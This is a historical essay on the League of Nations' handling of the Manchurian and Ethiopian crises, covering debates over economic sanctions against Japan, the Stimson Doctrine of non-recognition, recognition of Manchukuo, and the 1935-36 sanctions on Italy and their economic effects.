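Japan depended heavily on foreign trade, above all with the United States. In 1929 Americans bought about 43 per cent of Japan's exports. Raw silk made up more than a third of Japan's total exports, and almost all of it went to American mills. Cotton textiles were another leading industry, but Japan grew almost no cotton and bought it mainly from the United States and British India. It also imported most of its oil, largely from American companies.

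Some contemporaries therefore expected a boycott to work. Thorne quotes a letter of 2 February 1932 to the British foreign secretary, John Simon, from Arthur Salter, who had until recently run the League's economic section. Salter urged action because Japan was "more susceptible than almost any other" country to economic isolation. That month A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, and Newton Baker, a former American secretary of war, organised a petition asking their government to join any boycott the League might call.

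The same figures show why the League could do little alone. If every member had stopped buying from Japan but the United States had not, Japan would have kept more than a third of its export market and nearly all its silk sales. American cotton and oil would also have kept arriving unless the British navy had stopped the ships.

Some evidence also suggests that economic hardship alone would not have swayed the army. American demand for silk collapsed in the Depression, and Japan's earnings from silk exports fell by more than half between 1929 and 1931. Few sanctions could have done more damage to that trade. The loss ruined many Japanese farmers, but it seems to have strengthened the officers who wanted an empire in Manchuria. A cut in oil supplies, which nobody tried in these years, would have been a different kind of pressure because the army and navy needed oil to operate.

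China's own boycott sharply cut Japanese sales in the country. In January 1932 Japanese officials at Shanghai demanded that the city suppress the boycott organisations. The mayor accepted the demands, but Japanese marines attacked anyway. Governments considering sanctions could see that Japan might answer economic pressure with force, and British property in the Far East was an obvious target.

### Washington

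President Herbert Hoover was willing to co-operate with the League only in applying moral pressure. A memorandum for his cabinet in the autumn of 1931 ruled out economic and military sanctions as "the roads to war". An official may have drafted it for him, but Hoover held this position until he left office in March 1933.

Stimson began almost as cautiously. In October 1931 he told the League that it had "permanent and already tested machinery" for such disputes (Teaching American History, *The Secretary of State to the Consul at Geneva*, 1931). He wanted the League to use all the pressure within its power, while the United States acted on its own. On 19 November he told Charles Dawes, the American envoy following the Council's talks in Paris, that Washington would not impose an embargo but that the American fleet would probably not interfere with anyone else's. This bore on Britain's old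 worry about blockades, but a private and qualified remark was a weak basis for risking war.

As the fighting spread, Stimson became more interested in economic pressure, or at least in keeping Japan unsure whether the United States would use it. Hoover wanted to remove that uncertainty. In May 1932, while Stimson was returning from Europe, his deputy William Castle said publicly that the United States would not take part in a boycott. The most Stimson could offer was non-recognition. Thorne cites the historian Armin Rappaport's view that anyone in Tokyo could see that the secretary of state's belligerence was "a mere façade".

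### London

Britain, whose navy any blockade would have needed, was in the middle of a financial crisis. A coalition government formed a few weeks earlier, mainly to balance the budget, took the country off the gold standard on 21 September 1931, the day China appealed to the League. Norway, Sweden and Denmark followed before the month ended. Governments facing mass unemployment were reluctant to give up export markets.

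Britain's military position was even worse, and the chiefs of staff called it "about as bad as it could be" in their review for 1932. British territory in the Far East, the coast of India and a vast amount of shipping were all open to attack. The naval base at Singapore was unfinished, and most of the fleet was in European waters. According to Thorne, the cabinet papers, including a committee report of 2 March 1932 on sanctions against Japan, show that Britain was determined not to fight over Shanghai and could not have done so.

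Weakness was only part of the explanation. British observers in Shanghai thought Japan was at fault, but once the fighting began they preferred a Japanese victory because they thought it would be safer for the city's foreign quarter. Simon reported this view to the cabinet. J. H. Thomas, the minister for the dominions, wanted to abolish Article 16. Francis Lindley, the ambassador in Tokyo, complained in February 1933 that the League's principles were being applied as if they had come down "directly from Heaven". He thought China should have made terms with Japan at the start.

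Doubts about China contributed a good deal to such views. Its government controlled only part of the country, and Chinese nationalists wanted to end Britain's own treaty rights there. Japan exploited these concerns. *Peace or sovereignty?* (Myrup 2026) quotes an August 1932 speech in which the Japanese foreign minister, Yasuya Uchida, called his country's actions "essentially identical" with what other powers had done in similar circumstances. Several of the governments judging Japan had used force to protect their interests in China. But after February 1933 these doubts could no longer explain inaction, because 42 governments had agreed that China was not responsible for what had happened since Mukden.

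Britain's one coercive step was to stop issuing new licences for arms exports to China and Japan, which Simon announced on 27 February 1933. No other major supplier joined, and Britain lifted the ban on 13 March. Since the ban covered both countries, it was hardly a penalty on Japan. Japan had a large arms industry and China needed foreign weapons far more, so a lasting embargo would have done more harm to China, the victim. Two days after the ban ended, the League committee following the dispute set up a subcommittee to consider arms exports.

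### Moscow and Tokyo

The Soviet Union bordered Manchuria and partly owned its main northern railway, so it could have put more military pressure on Japan than any League member. Instead it offered Japan a non-aggression pact in December 1931. When the League invited the Soviet Union to join the follow-up committee in 1933, it declined but promised to go along with any step towards a quick and just settlement, according to notes to a reprint of the Assembly's report (League of Nations, 1933). The United States sent a representative who had no vote.

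Patience was also defensible in the first three months. Kijuro Shidehara, the Japanese foreign minister in the autumn of 1931, wanted good relations with the West, and both Stimson and the British hoped he would regain control of the army. Public threats might have united the country behind the officers. The *Manchester Guardian*, which later attacked the League's timidity, warned on 30 September that nobody knew "whether the soldiers or politicians really rule Japan".

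By the end of 1931, it was fairly clear that Japan's civilian ministers could not restrain the army. The cabinet fell in December, and in May 1932 naval officers murdered the new prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai. Hope in the civilian ministers explains the League's caution in September and October 1931 well, but not its caution in 1932, by which time the civilians were gone or following the army.

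### Impossible or unwanted?

Noel-Baker and Cecil later held that firmer leadership in London could have saved Manchuria. Thorne is sceptical, and his best evidence comes from Cecil, who wrote privately in January 1932 that he had long believed an economic blockade "impracticable except as a part of belligerent action". Cecil's 1941 memoir put most of the blame on the British government and said much less about this difficulty. Salter also changed his mind, and by 1936 he thought sanctions useless unless the states imposing them were ready to back them with armed force. Thorne's *The Limits of Foreign Policy* (1972) sets out the wider constraints on the Western powers.

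Zara Steiner, in *The Lights That Failed* (2005), places the crisis in the "hinge years" of 1929–33, alongside the Depression and the struggle over disarmament, and regards it as a serious but not fatal setback for the League. *The League of Nations starts its "conciliation machinery"*, a web history of the inquiry, draws on her work for the older problem of who would enforce sanctions. Ian Nish, in *Japan's Struggle with Internationalism* (1993), pays more attention to Tokyo, where many diplomats and some ministers wanted to stay in the League. If he is right, outside pressure could have helped these officials or destroyed their influence, and Western governments had no good way to know which.

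Lojkó comes closest to saying that action was unwanted. He accepts the usual explanations, such as the absence of the United States and the Depression, but thinks them insufficient. British diplomats in East Asia had grown up when great powers settled such matters by force and bargaining, and many of them did not believe in the new rules. Lindley's dispatches support him, but ambassadors did not decide policy, and Britain would have had no fleet at Singapore even if its government had fully believed in the Covenant.

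Expelling the Japanese army from Manchuria would have required a war that no League member had much hope of winning. A trade embargo strong enough to threaten Japan needed American participation, which Hoover had refused. The members could still have declared a breach of the Covenant, withdrawn their ambassadors from Tokyo or imposed an arms embargo on Japan alone, all of which would have required far less of them. Cecil later wrote that in November 1931 Simon would not even urge the withdrawal of ambassadors. These steps probably would not have saved Manchuria, and governments that expected them to fail saw little reason to offend Japan by trying.

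## Refusing to recognise conquest: the Stimson Doctrine

The one lasting measure governments took against Japan over Manchuria was refusing to accept the conquest as lawful. The United States announced this policy first, and it became known as the Stimson Doctrine, after the American secretary of state.

### The notes of 7 January 1932

Four days after Japanese troops took Chinchow, Stimson sent the same note to Japan and China. Stimson (1932), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)*, refused to accept any "situation de facto" (a state of affairs created on the ground), or any treaty between the two countries, that harmed American treaty rights in China. These included rights connected with China's independence and territory, and with the "open door" policy of equal commercial access for all countries. He also refused to recognise anything brought about by means contrary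 to the 1928 Pact of Paris (the Kellogg–Briand Pact).

The part of the doctrine about American rights had a precedent. In 1915 Japan forced China to accept most of the Twenty-One Demands, and Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan told both governments that the United States would not recognise the result. Papers Past's *China and Japan*, a press summary from that May, lists Bryan's grounds as treaty rights, China's integrity and the open door, and Stimson cited all three again. Bryan's refusal changed little. The 1915 agreements extended Japan's lease and railway rights in southern Manchuria to 99 years, and Japan was still exercising them in 1931.

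The reference to the Kellogg–Briand Pact was new. China, Japan, the United States and most other countries had renounced war in the pact and promised to settle their disputes peacefully. Bryan had objected to agreements that hurt American interests, but Stimson could now object to the use of force itself, whoever it harmed. The pact contained no penalties, so non-recognition was the first consequence for breaking it, though a mild one.

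### Why Washington chose it

Hoover had already ruled out sanctions. According to the U.S. State Department, few people thought American interests in Manchuria important enough for military intervention, and the Depression left little support for economic penalties. Hoover had suggested non-recognition to Stimson in November 1931. The policy required no ships, no vote in Congress and no help from other governments.

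*The Stimson Doctrine*, an article on how Franklin Roosevelt's administration handled the policy, sets out the historian Richard Current's view that Hoover and Stimson had two different doctrines. Hoover wanted to support the peace pact through disarmament and saw non-recognition as an alternative to sanctions, while Stimson saw it as a possible first step towards them. Roosevelt, who succeeded Hoover in March 1933, kept the policy despite the doubts of his advisers Raymond Moley and Rexford Tugwell.

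Stimson hoped that other parties to the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, which had promised to respect China's independence, would send similar notes. The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, an index of American diplomatic correspondence, shows that Britain, France and the Netherlands declined within five days. Britain only asked Japan to confirm that it would keep the door open to trade. France said on 19 January that it agreed with Stimson's principles. According to Papers Past's *American Note to Japan*, a press report of the time, educated Chinese in Peking compared the note to a dragon's head with a rat's tail.

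The note may even have delayed a request for sanctions. On 8 January the Chinese foreign minister, Eugene Chen, received the note and told the American consul general that China meant to break off relations with Japan and ask the League for economic sanctions under Article 16. A second telegram that day reported that China had studied the note and put its plans on hold. Chen's government asked about a conference under the Nine-Power Treaty, but Washington saw no immediate need for one. China's leaders were divided, so the note was probably not the only reason for their restraint. Chen resigned later that month in protest at a policy he considered passive.

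### The League adopts the principle

On 16 February 1932 twelve members of the League Council told Japan that no member should recognise a change of territory made in disregard of Article 10. The Assembly took up the idea in March. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1932) observed that the small states defended the Covenant most firmly, while the great powers, which would have to do most of the enforcing, said much less. But Simon, for Britain, moved some way towards the American position.

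The Assembly adopted the principle on 11 March by 44 votes. China and Japan abstained, so the vote counted as unanimous, as Simon told Parliament (Hansard, 1932). The Assembly declared it "incumbent upon the members" not to recognise any situation, treaty or agreement obtained by means contrary to the Covenant or the Pact of Paris (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). In his note, Stimson had announced only what the United States intended to do. The Assembly went further by describing a duty of every member, but it set no penalty for ignoring it.

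Members then had to work out what the duty meant for a passport officer or a postmaster. In June 1933 an advisory committee of the Assembly sent governments seven recommendations, which Anthony Eden listed in Hansard (1933):

| Subject | The committee's advice |
|---|---|
| Treaties | Manchukuo could not become a party to general international conventions. |
| Post | Governments should remember that Manchukuo did not belong to the Universal Postal Union. |
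| Currency | Exchange markets should not quote its currency officially. |
| Jobs and concessions | Governments could, if they wished, warn their citizens of the risks of accepting either from Manchukuo. |
| Passports | Governments should not recognise Manchukuo passports. |
| Consuls | Consuls should do nothing that implied recognition of the new authorities. |
| Drugs | Governments should follow set precautions over shipments of opium and other dangerous drugs. |

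None of this stopped trade with Manchukuo or lending to Japan. Washington was cautious even about these small steps. Phillips records in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that the United States gave its response orally and in confidence because its envoy expected a written reply to leak.

Mail caused the most trouble. The fastest route for letters from Europe to Shanghai ran through Siberia and Manchuria. After mail stopped crossing Manchukuo, a British member of parliament complained of delays (Hansard, 1934). That year the League's committee had to consider how post offices could settle accounts with the postal service of a government their countries did not recognise.

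### What a refusal to recognise can withhold

Recognition matters most in foreign courts and banks. Haile Selassie, Ethiopia's exiled emperor, for example, sued the company Cable and Wireless in England for money it owed Ethiopia under a contract made before the Italian conquest. He won in July 1938 because Britain still regarded him as Ethiopia's lawful ruler. The company appealed, and before the appeal was over Britain recognised the king of Italy as emperor of Ethiopia. In December the Court of Appeal held that the claim now belonged to Italy, although the facts in Ethiopia had not changed since the first judgment.

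Non-recognition can also discourage loans and investment. A foreign bank that lent to Manchukuo, or a firm that bought a mine there, ran the risk that China would one day recover the territory and refuse to honour the contract. This risk mattered less because Japan supplied most of the capital itself. Non-recognition also does not remove the conquering army, which can hold a city without legal title, much as a state can run an AI system that no other state approves of.

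The refusal could also leave foreign businesses without protection. In 1934–35 Manchukuo set up an oil monopoly that drove American, British and Dutch companies out of the market. Their governments protested to Tokyo, which answered that Manchukuo was an independent country responsible for its own policies. Because these governments did not recognise Manchukuo, they could not take their complaint to its government instead.

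### Who recognised Manchukuo

Japan recognised Manchukuo on 15 September 1932 and signed a treaty with it the same day. *The Chinese Chargé (Yen) to the Secretary of State* protested that the treaty let Japan station troops in China's north-eastern provinces at will. Other governments were slow to recognise Manchukuo.

| Date | Government | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | El Salvador | A League member under a military dictator; it announced the decision in May. |
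| 29 November 1937 | Italy | Still a League member; it had joined Japan and Germany in the Anti-Comintern Pact, a treaty against international communism, that month. |
| 2 December 1937 | Nationalist Spain | Francisco Franco's side in the civil war, which did not hold Spain's League seat. |
| February–May 1938 | Germany | Adolf Hitler announced recognition in February, and a treaty followed in May. |
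| 1939 | Hungary and Slovakia | Hungary was a League member; Slovakia was a German client state. |
| November–December 1940 | Wang Jingwei's government in Nanking; Romania | Wang ruled part of China under Japanese control. |
| April 1941 | Soviet Union | It promised to respect Manchukuo's territory, in a neutrality pact with Japan. |
| May–August 1941 | Bulgaria, Finland, Croatia, Thailand and Denmark | German or Japanese partners, or countries under occupation. |
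| 1943 | Burma and the Philippines | Governments that Japan had set up during its occupation. |

Lists of the states that recognised Manchukuo differ over doubtful cases such as the Dominican Republic, Poland and Vichy France. Poland exchanged notes with Manchukuo in 1938 to protect the many Poles living there, but stated that this was not recognition.

Formal compliance was therefore good for almost six years, and most of the governments that later recognised Manchukuo were close to Japan or Germany. In practice, governments were less strict. British consuls stayed at their posts in Manchuria and dealt with the local authorities. The Soviet Union sold Manchukuo the main northern railway in 1935, and Germany signed a trade agreement with it in April 1936, nearly two years before recognising it. Even China, after a truce in 1933, arranged for trains and mail to cross the new border. These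 dealings kept daily life going without conceding legal title, but they made non-recognition less inconvenient for Japan.

### How Britain and France recognised Italy's conquest

The principle lasted a much shorter time in the Ethiopian case. Germany recognised the Italian annexation in October 1936, and Austria, Hungary, Japan and Switzerland did so before the end of the year. In December Britain and France replaced their legations in Addis Ababa with consulates, accepting Italy's control of the country but not its legality.

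Italy wanted full recognition, so it would receive a new French ambassador only if his credentials were addressed to the king of Italy as "Emperor of Ethiopia". France refused, and for two years it had no ambassador in Rome.

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister from May 1937, wanted better relations with Italy and was willing to recognise its conquest of Abyssinia in exchange. In an agreement of 16 April 1938, Britain promised to seek the League's consent to recognition, and Italy gave assurances about Spain, where its troops were fighting for Franco. On 12 May the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, asked the League Council to let each member decide for itself whether to recognise the conquest. Haile Selassie came to argue against him. China, the Soviet Union, New Zealand and Bolivia objected, but most of the Council agreed with Halifax, and it took no formal vote. France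 sent an ambassador on Italy's terms that autumn, and Britain gave full recognition on 16 November 1938. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Mexico never recognised the conquest.

Britain and France had little reason to make a similar offer over Manchukuo. Recognising it would have offended China and the United States, and Japan was offering nothing comparable to the goodwill they wanted from Italy. They could recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in exchange for that goodwill without giving up territory of their own.

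### Did it cost Japan anything?

The U.S. State Department calls the doctrine "incredibly ineffectual" against Japanese expansion. Japan attacked Shanghai three weeks after Stimson's note and set up Manchukuo less than six weeks after that. American firms kept selling Japan cotton and oil. On this evidence, non-recognition failed completely to coerce Japan.

Japanese governments did care about non-recognition, though. Stimson's speech defending the policy in August 1932 caused an outcry in Japan, which Grew (1932), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, put down to a "tempest in a teapot", or perhaps a guilty conscience. Japan was still seeking recognition of Manchukuo in its talks with the United States in 1941. The policy put real pressure on Japan, but never nearly enough to make it give up Manchuria to end the dispute.

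Critics also call non-recognition a substitute for action. This criticism is less persuasive for the United States, because Hoover would not have imposed an embargo in any case and the likely alternative was another protest. It applies better to the League, whose Assembly adopted its resolution "pending the steps which it may ultimately take" and followed it with only a report and more non-recognition. Governments could tell their voters that they had upheld the Covenant while their trade with Japan continued.

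O'Mahoney's *Denying the Spoils of War* examines 21 cases of conquest and accepts that non-recognition neither coerces nor deters. He considers it a symbolic sanction, by which states show one another that they still regard the rule against conquest as binding. This explains why governments continue to use a measure that rarely changes the offender's behaviour. It also explains why British and French recognition of Italy's conquest of Abyssinia, in 1938, did more damage than its small practical effect would suggest, since two leading League members had shown that the rule was negotiable.

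### Did it keep legal claims alive?

Manchuria returned to China after the Soviet army overran it in August 1945. The United States, Britain and China had promised this in the Cairo Declaration of 1943. But they had also promised to return Formosa, now Taiwan, which China had ceded to Japan by treaty in 1895 and which other states had long accepted as Japanese. Japan's defeat restored both territories to China, whether or not other states had recognised Japan's title to them. China's legal claim to Manchuria also did not protect China from its allies. Britain and the United States agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that the Soviet Union should have a naval base and a share of the railways in Manchuria, and China had to consent afterwards.

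Britain had recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, but British and Ethiopian forces defeated the Italians in 1941. Haile Selassie entered Addis Ababa on 5 May, five years to the day after Italian troops had. Because of its earlier recognition of the conquest, Britain could treat Ethiopia as occupied enemy territory, and British officers at first administered it on that basis. Britain acknowledged Ethiopia's independence in a January 1942 agreement but kept considerable control for several more years.

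The League's records preserved some annexed states' claims to membership. The membership list that the U.S. State Department reprints gives no end date for Ethiopia, or for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940. When Germany announced in 1938 that Austria was no longer a member, the Assembly decided that this was not a notice of withdrawal, although the League stopped asking Austria for contributions.

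American states wrote non-recognition into treaties in 1933, and in 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared that no state should recognise the acquisition of territory by force as lawful. Lawyers still disagree about how binding the duty is. *L'obligation de non-reconnaissance des situations créées par le recours illicite*, a French legal study, defends it against writers who call it "fanciful" and bankrupt. Sceptics can cite many cases in which states applied it inconsistently, including Ethiopia.

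The Baltic states are the best evidence for the value of preserving a claim. On 23 July 1940 the American diplomat Sumner Welles condemned the Soviet takeover, and the United States refused to recognise the annexation for fifty-one years. It froze Baltic assets, let the three countries' diplomats stay in Washington, and paid for their legations out of the frozen money. Britain was less consistent. In the late 1960s it used Baltic gold held in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union, and had to replace the gold after 1991.

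The Soviet Union's weakness and the Baltic independence movements made independence possible in 1991, but the legal claim let the three governments present themselves as the restored states of 1940 and recover property abroad. On the same basis, Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants, which left hundreds of thousands of Soviet-era settlers without it.

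## The sanctions imposed on Italy and what they did

When Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, League members imposed sanctions, which they had avoided doing over Manchuria. Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 had backed down under League pressure. Italy was the first state to ignore the threat of sanctions, as the history website Bunk points out, so members had to carry it out. By 18 November, 46 days after the invasion, most members were restricting trade with Italy.

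### The finding against Italy

On 5 October the Council gave six of its members two days to establish the facts. Their report appears in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs. They had to decide whether a war existed and, if so, whether Italy had started it in breach of the Covenant. As evidence of war they quoted Italy's own announcements, including a proclamation that its troops had orders to cross the frontier river and a communiqué about the bombing of Adowa. They added that Article 16 could apply without a declaration of war, which closed the loophole Japan had used in Manchuria. Italy had also breached Article 12, because the dispute was already before the Council under Article 15 and Italy attacked before the Council could report.

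On 7 October the Council's president, Enrique Ruiz Guiñazú of Argentina, asked each member in turn for its opinion. Thirteen members and Ethiopia agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of Article 12. The Italian delegate, Baron Pompeo Aloisi, wanted to wait until the next morning so he could consult Rome, but Ruiz Guiñazú refused. Aloisi later asked the Assembly why the League had taken seventeen months over Manchuria and only one over Italy, which was a fair complaint about inconsistency but did not rebut the charge against Italy.

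Under the rules of 1921, each government still had to decide for itself whether Italy had broken the Covenant. Edvard Beneš, the Assembly's president, had argued in 1921 that the Council should decide for everyone. Rather than call a vote, he let delegates who disagreed say so from the platform and counted the silence of the rest as agreement. TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions*, a short history, reports a vote of fifty to one with three abstentions, but the minutes record speeches and no vote. The 1921 rules had made it easy for a government to do nothing, but under Beneš's procedure doing nothing meant accepting the finding, and a government that wanted to stay out had to say so in public.

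Besides Italy, three members dissented from the finding that Italy had broken the Covenant. Austria was grateful to Italy for helping to protect its independence. Hungary said that losing its exports to Italy would upset its finances, and Albania cited its alliance with Italy. Switzerland accepted the finding but reserved the right to judge which sanctions would endanger its neutrality.

### The Co-ordination Committee

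On 10 October the Assembly recommended that members set up a committee, with one delegate each, to co-ordinate their measures. Poland's delegate pointed out that this Co-ordination Committee was a conference and not an organ of the Council or the Assembly. The unanimity rule therefore did not apply, and neither Austria nor Hungary could block its work. The committee could only send "proposals" to governments, and each government decided whether to adopt them. According to *Procedure for Applying Sanctions* (1936), a note in an American law journal, 52 states sent delegations, including the three that had dissented.

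A smaller group, soon known as the Committee of Eighteen, did most of the work. Pierre Laval of France suggested calling it the "Committee of Initiative", but the Argentine and Swiss delegates did not want their countries to appear to be taking the initiative, so it was at first called the "Little Committee". Anthony Eden, for Britain, pressed for a decision the same day, and the full committee adopted an arms embargo by the end of 11 October.

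The League probably would not have imposed sanctions without Britain's lead, as Smith argues in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, a thesis based on British cabinet papers. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, attributes that lead largely to domestic politics. Recent by-elections had convinced ministers that refusing sanctions would bring a crushing defeat at the general election of 14 November. Above all, ministers wanted to avoid a war with Italy. But Baer, in *Sanctions and Security*, finds that League members gave limited sanctions a fair prospect of success.

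### The five proposals

The committee adopted five main proposals in nine days. The figures below come from League experts who counted governments' replies up to 30 January 1936.

| Proposal | Adopted | What governments would do | Accepted by | In force in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Arms | 11 October | Stop arms exports to Italy and lift any ban on arms for Ethiopia | 52 | 50 |
| II. Finance | 14 October | Stop loans, credits and share issues for Italy's government, firms and residents | 52 | 48 |
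| III. Imports | 19 October | Stop buying goods from Italy and its colonies, except gold and silver | 50 | 44 |
| IV. Selected exports | 19 October | Stop selling Italy transport animals, rubber, aluminium, tin, iron ore, scrap iron and several metals used in steel alloys | 51 | 47 |
| V. Mutual support | 19 October | Help one another to replace lost trade | 46, and 3 more in principle | – |

The League of Nations handbook concedes that members did not apply Article 16 in full.

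The main pressure was financial. In 1934 Italy imported goods worth 7.7 billion lire and exported only 5.2 billion, according to The Economist's *The Gold Reserve and Import Restrictions*. Proposal II stopped Italy from borrowing from members to cover such a gap, and Proposal III stopped it from selling to them. Italy would have to pay for imports out of its reserves, and members would still accept its gold.

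On 6 November the Committee of Eighteen closed a gap in this scheme. Many countries traded with Italy through clearing agreements. Their importers paid for Italian goods into a special account, and their exporters to Italy drew payment from it, so little gold or currency crossed the border. The committee asked governments to stop accepting new lire into these accounts as payment for exports. It also exempted books, newspapers, maps and printed music from the import ban.

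Customs officers had to decide which goods counted as Italian. A coat made abroad from Italian cloth was exempt from the ban if work done outside Italy made up at least 25 per cent of its value. The League's experts later recommended a much higher threshold, perhaps 50 per cent, because officers could recognise a large amount of foreign work more easily than a small one.

Unlike Britain's brief arms embargo of 1933, Proposal I distinguished between the attacker and the victim. But it was less useful than it seemed, because Italy made its own weapons and Ethiopia had little money to buy any.

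Proposal IV drew the most criticism. The committee had chosen goods whose supply members largely controlled, which left out steel, copper and oil. Spain's delegate objected that it made little sense to ban ore but allow steel, since arms were made from steel, and that the ban would hurt only Italian foundry workers. Robert Coulondre of France accepted the logic but replied that importing steel would cost Italy more than making it. Winston Churchill later observed that aluminium, which members refused to sell to Italy, was almost the only metal that Italy produced in surplus. He called the whole scheme "such half-hearted sanctions as the aggressor would tolerate". Coulondre's defence was reasonable if the purpose was to drain Italy's reserves, but Proposal IV was a very weak way to deprive an army of supplies. The Committee of Eighteen agreed in principle to add oil, coal, iron and steel in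 Proposal IV A, but governments never put it into force.

### The gaps

Governments accepted the measures quickly. By 31 October, 50 had agreed to the arms embargo, 47 to the financial measures and 46 to the import ban, according to *Nations and Sanctions*, a press report. They then needed legal powers to apply them. Ireland attached the full text to an Act of parliament, and the Irish Statute Book reproduces it as *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee*. Canada's government could act by order because a 1919 law already allowed it to carry out the peace treaties.

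Most of the governments that were slow to act were in Latin America. At the end of January 1936 Argentina's import ban was still a bill, Venezuela was still considering Proposals III and IV, and Peru's import ban applied only to goods leaving Italy after 20 February. These delays cost the League less than the gaps closer to Italy:

- Austria, Hungary and Albania applied none of the proposals.
- Switzerland applied Proposals I, II and IV but kept buying Italian goods. *Sanctions Policy*, a press summary of League figures, reports that its imports from Italy fell slightly, while Yugoslavia's almost stopped.
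- Germany, now outside the League, could sell Italy coal and other supplies. Time described Switzerland and Austria as the route for war materials.
- The United States banned arms sales to both sides but left other trade legal.

Neighbouring states that stayed out of the sanctions could also re-export Italian goods as their own, so Canada's customs minister could demand certificates of origin for goods from Germany, Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and Albania.

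States that applied the sanctions could also keep selling Italy anything not on the list. According to the same League figures, Soviet exports to Italy were 539,000 gold dollars, up from about 458,000 a year earlier. This was legal because the sanctions did not cover oil or grain.

### Italian trade month by month

Italy stopped publishing its trade statistics, so the League's experts estimated its trade from the returns of its trading partners. They expected the estimates to show the general trend but not to be exact. The figures for November and December cover 47 countries and are in millions of gold dollars at the old American rate.

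| | November 1934 | November 1935 | December 1934 | December 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian exports | 20.9 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| Italian imports | 23.6 | 29.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 |

In November 1935 Italy's trade was about 24 per cent higher than a year earlier. The government had rushed in supplies before the sanctions began, and the import ban exempted Italian goods already on their way. Trade fell to 79 per cent of its year-earlier level in December and 55 per cent in February, according to a press report in Papers Past, though the February returns were incomplete. *More Acute*, a report from April 1936, linked the faster decline to the end of the exemptions for goods in transit and predicted that critics of the sanctions might have to withdraw their criticism.

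Italy bought less of many things that members were still free to sell. In January 1936 its wheat imports were 30 per cent of normal, and its wool imports had almost stopped. The most likely reason is a lack of money, which Proposals II and III were meant to cause. But Italy had been short of foreign currency before the invasion. It had forced residents to sell their foreign balances to the Bank of Italy in December 1934 and had sharply restricted imports in February 1935. Some of the fall in imports would probably have happened without the League's sanctions.

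### Gold, the lira and fuel prices

The Bank of Italy's gold reserves followed a similar pattern, falling from 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934 to 3.9 billion on 20 October 1935 and 2.2 billion in August 1936, according to TWL Ethiopia. Italy lost 1.9 billion in the nearly ten months before the sanctions and 1.7 billion in roughly the next ten months. The sanctions did not visibly speed up the loss, but they may still have made it worse than it would have been, because in the later period Italy was importing much less and collecting gold from its citizens.

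Strang estimates that the import boycott needed roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, after which Italy would have had to abandon the war. This seems optimistic, because at the later rate of loss, Italy's gold reserves of October 1935 would have lasted nearly two years. A government would, however, run into serious trouble well before its gold ran out. Either way, the Italian army reached Addis Ababa less than six months after the sanctions began.

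The lira held its official value until 5 October 1936, when Italy devalued it by about 41 per cent. (TWL Ethiopia gives 59 per cent, which is roughly the share of its value that the lira kept.) The sanctions had ended by then, and France and Switzerland had just devalued their own currencies, so the sanctions only partly explain the devaluation.

Fuel prices rose sharply even though the sanctions never covered oil. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* reproduces the official Italian index of wholesale prices for 17 oil products (1928 = 100).

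| Month | Index |
|---|---|
| June 1935 | 85.1 |
| August 1935 | 93.1 |
| September 1935 | 102.8 |
| October 1935 | 107.9 |
| November 1935 | 120.3 |
| March 1936 | 128.1 |
| July 1936 | 121.3 |
| November 1936 | 100.7 |

The index rose by 41 per cent between June and November 1935. Ristuccia writes that it rose by more than 50 per cent, but the monthly figures do not support this. Half of the rise came by September, before any sanctions, and Ristuccia attributes it to traders' fear of an oil embargo. The Italian government then raised fuel taxes twice in October and kept prices high so that people would use less oil. It cut the tax on 18 July 1936, three days after the sanctions ended. The index is therefore good evidence that the threat of an embargo worried traders, but after October it mostly reflects Italian policy.

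### Self-sufficiency and state control

The Italian government responded by taking more control of foreign trade. It had already taken over the buying of foreign coal and some metals in the summer of 1935, and in October it created a state monopoly on importing and distributing oil products. In March 1936 Mussolini announced that Italy would aim for the greatest possible economic self-sufficiency, a policy known as autarky.

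Italy mined more coal, but not enough to make up for the fall in imports. Output rose from 0.99 million tonnes in 1935 to 1.58 million in 1936, while imports fell from 13.5 million to 8.7 million tonnes, so the extra output replaced only about an eighth of the loss. Domestic crude oil production stayed at about 16,000 tonnes.

DIW, a German economic research institute, estimated in 1936 that Italy had spent about 2 billion lire on countering the sanctions. The war itself had cost about 14 billion.

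### Did the sanctions rally Italians?

The regime described the sanctions as an economic siege and ordered towns to put up stone tablets recording the date the sanctions began. On 18 December 1935, Queen Elena led Italian women in giving their gold wedding rings to the state for a collection called "gold for the fatherland". Donors received rings of base metal in return. Even some opponents of Fascism contributed, including the philosopher Benedetto Croce, who gave his gold senator's medal.

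Many people have concluded that the sanctions strengthened Mussolini. *The League of Nations Economic Sanctions*, a Slovene study that compares the League's treatment of Yugoslavia and Italy, lists Italy's nationalist reaction among the reasons the sanctions failed. Croce's gift is good evidence for this view, because he had little to gain from pleasing the regime.

The ring collection is much weaker evidence. Italy was a dictatorship, and anyone still wearing a gold ring after 18 December had visibly not given it. Nobody could take an honest opinion poll. It is also hard to separate anger at the League from enthusiasm for the war, which the regime had been promoting for months, or from relief at the victory in May 1936. Mussolini pressed his generals to take Addis Ababa before the summer rains, partly because he feared that morale would flag. The sanctions probably gave him a short-term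 boost, and he made good use of it, but there is no good evidence that he would have lost much support without them.

### What the sanctions cost the states that applied them

By the spring of 1936 the states applying sanctions had lost an average of 44 per cent of their normal exports to Italy, according to *Effects of Sanctions*, a press summary of League figures. Britain's exports to Italy fell by 92 per cent, to £482,000 between December 1935 and June 1936 from £6,181,000 in the same months a year earlier. Dominion's *Big Trade Losses* (1936) reports that Walter Runciman, the British trade minister, gave the British figures to parliament and warned that sanctions did not explain all of the change.

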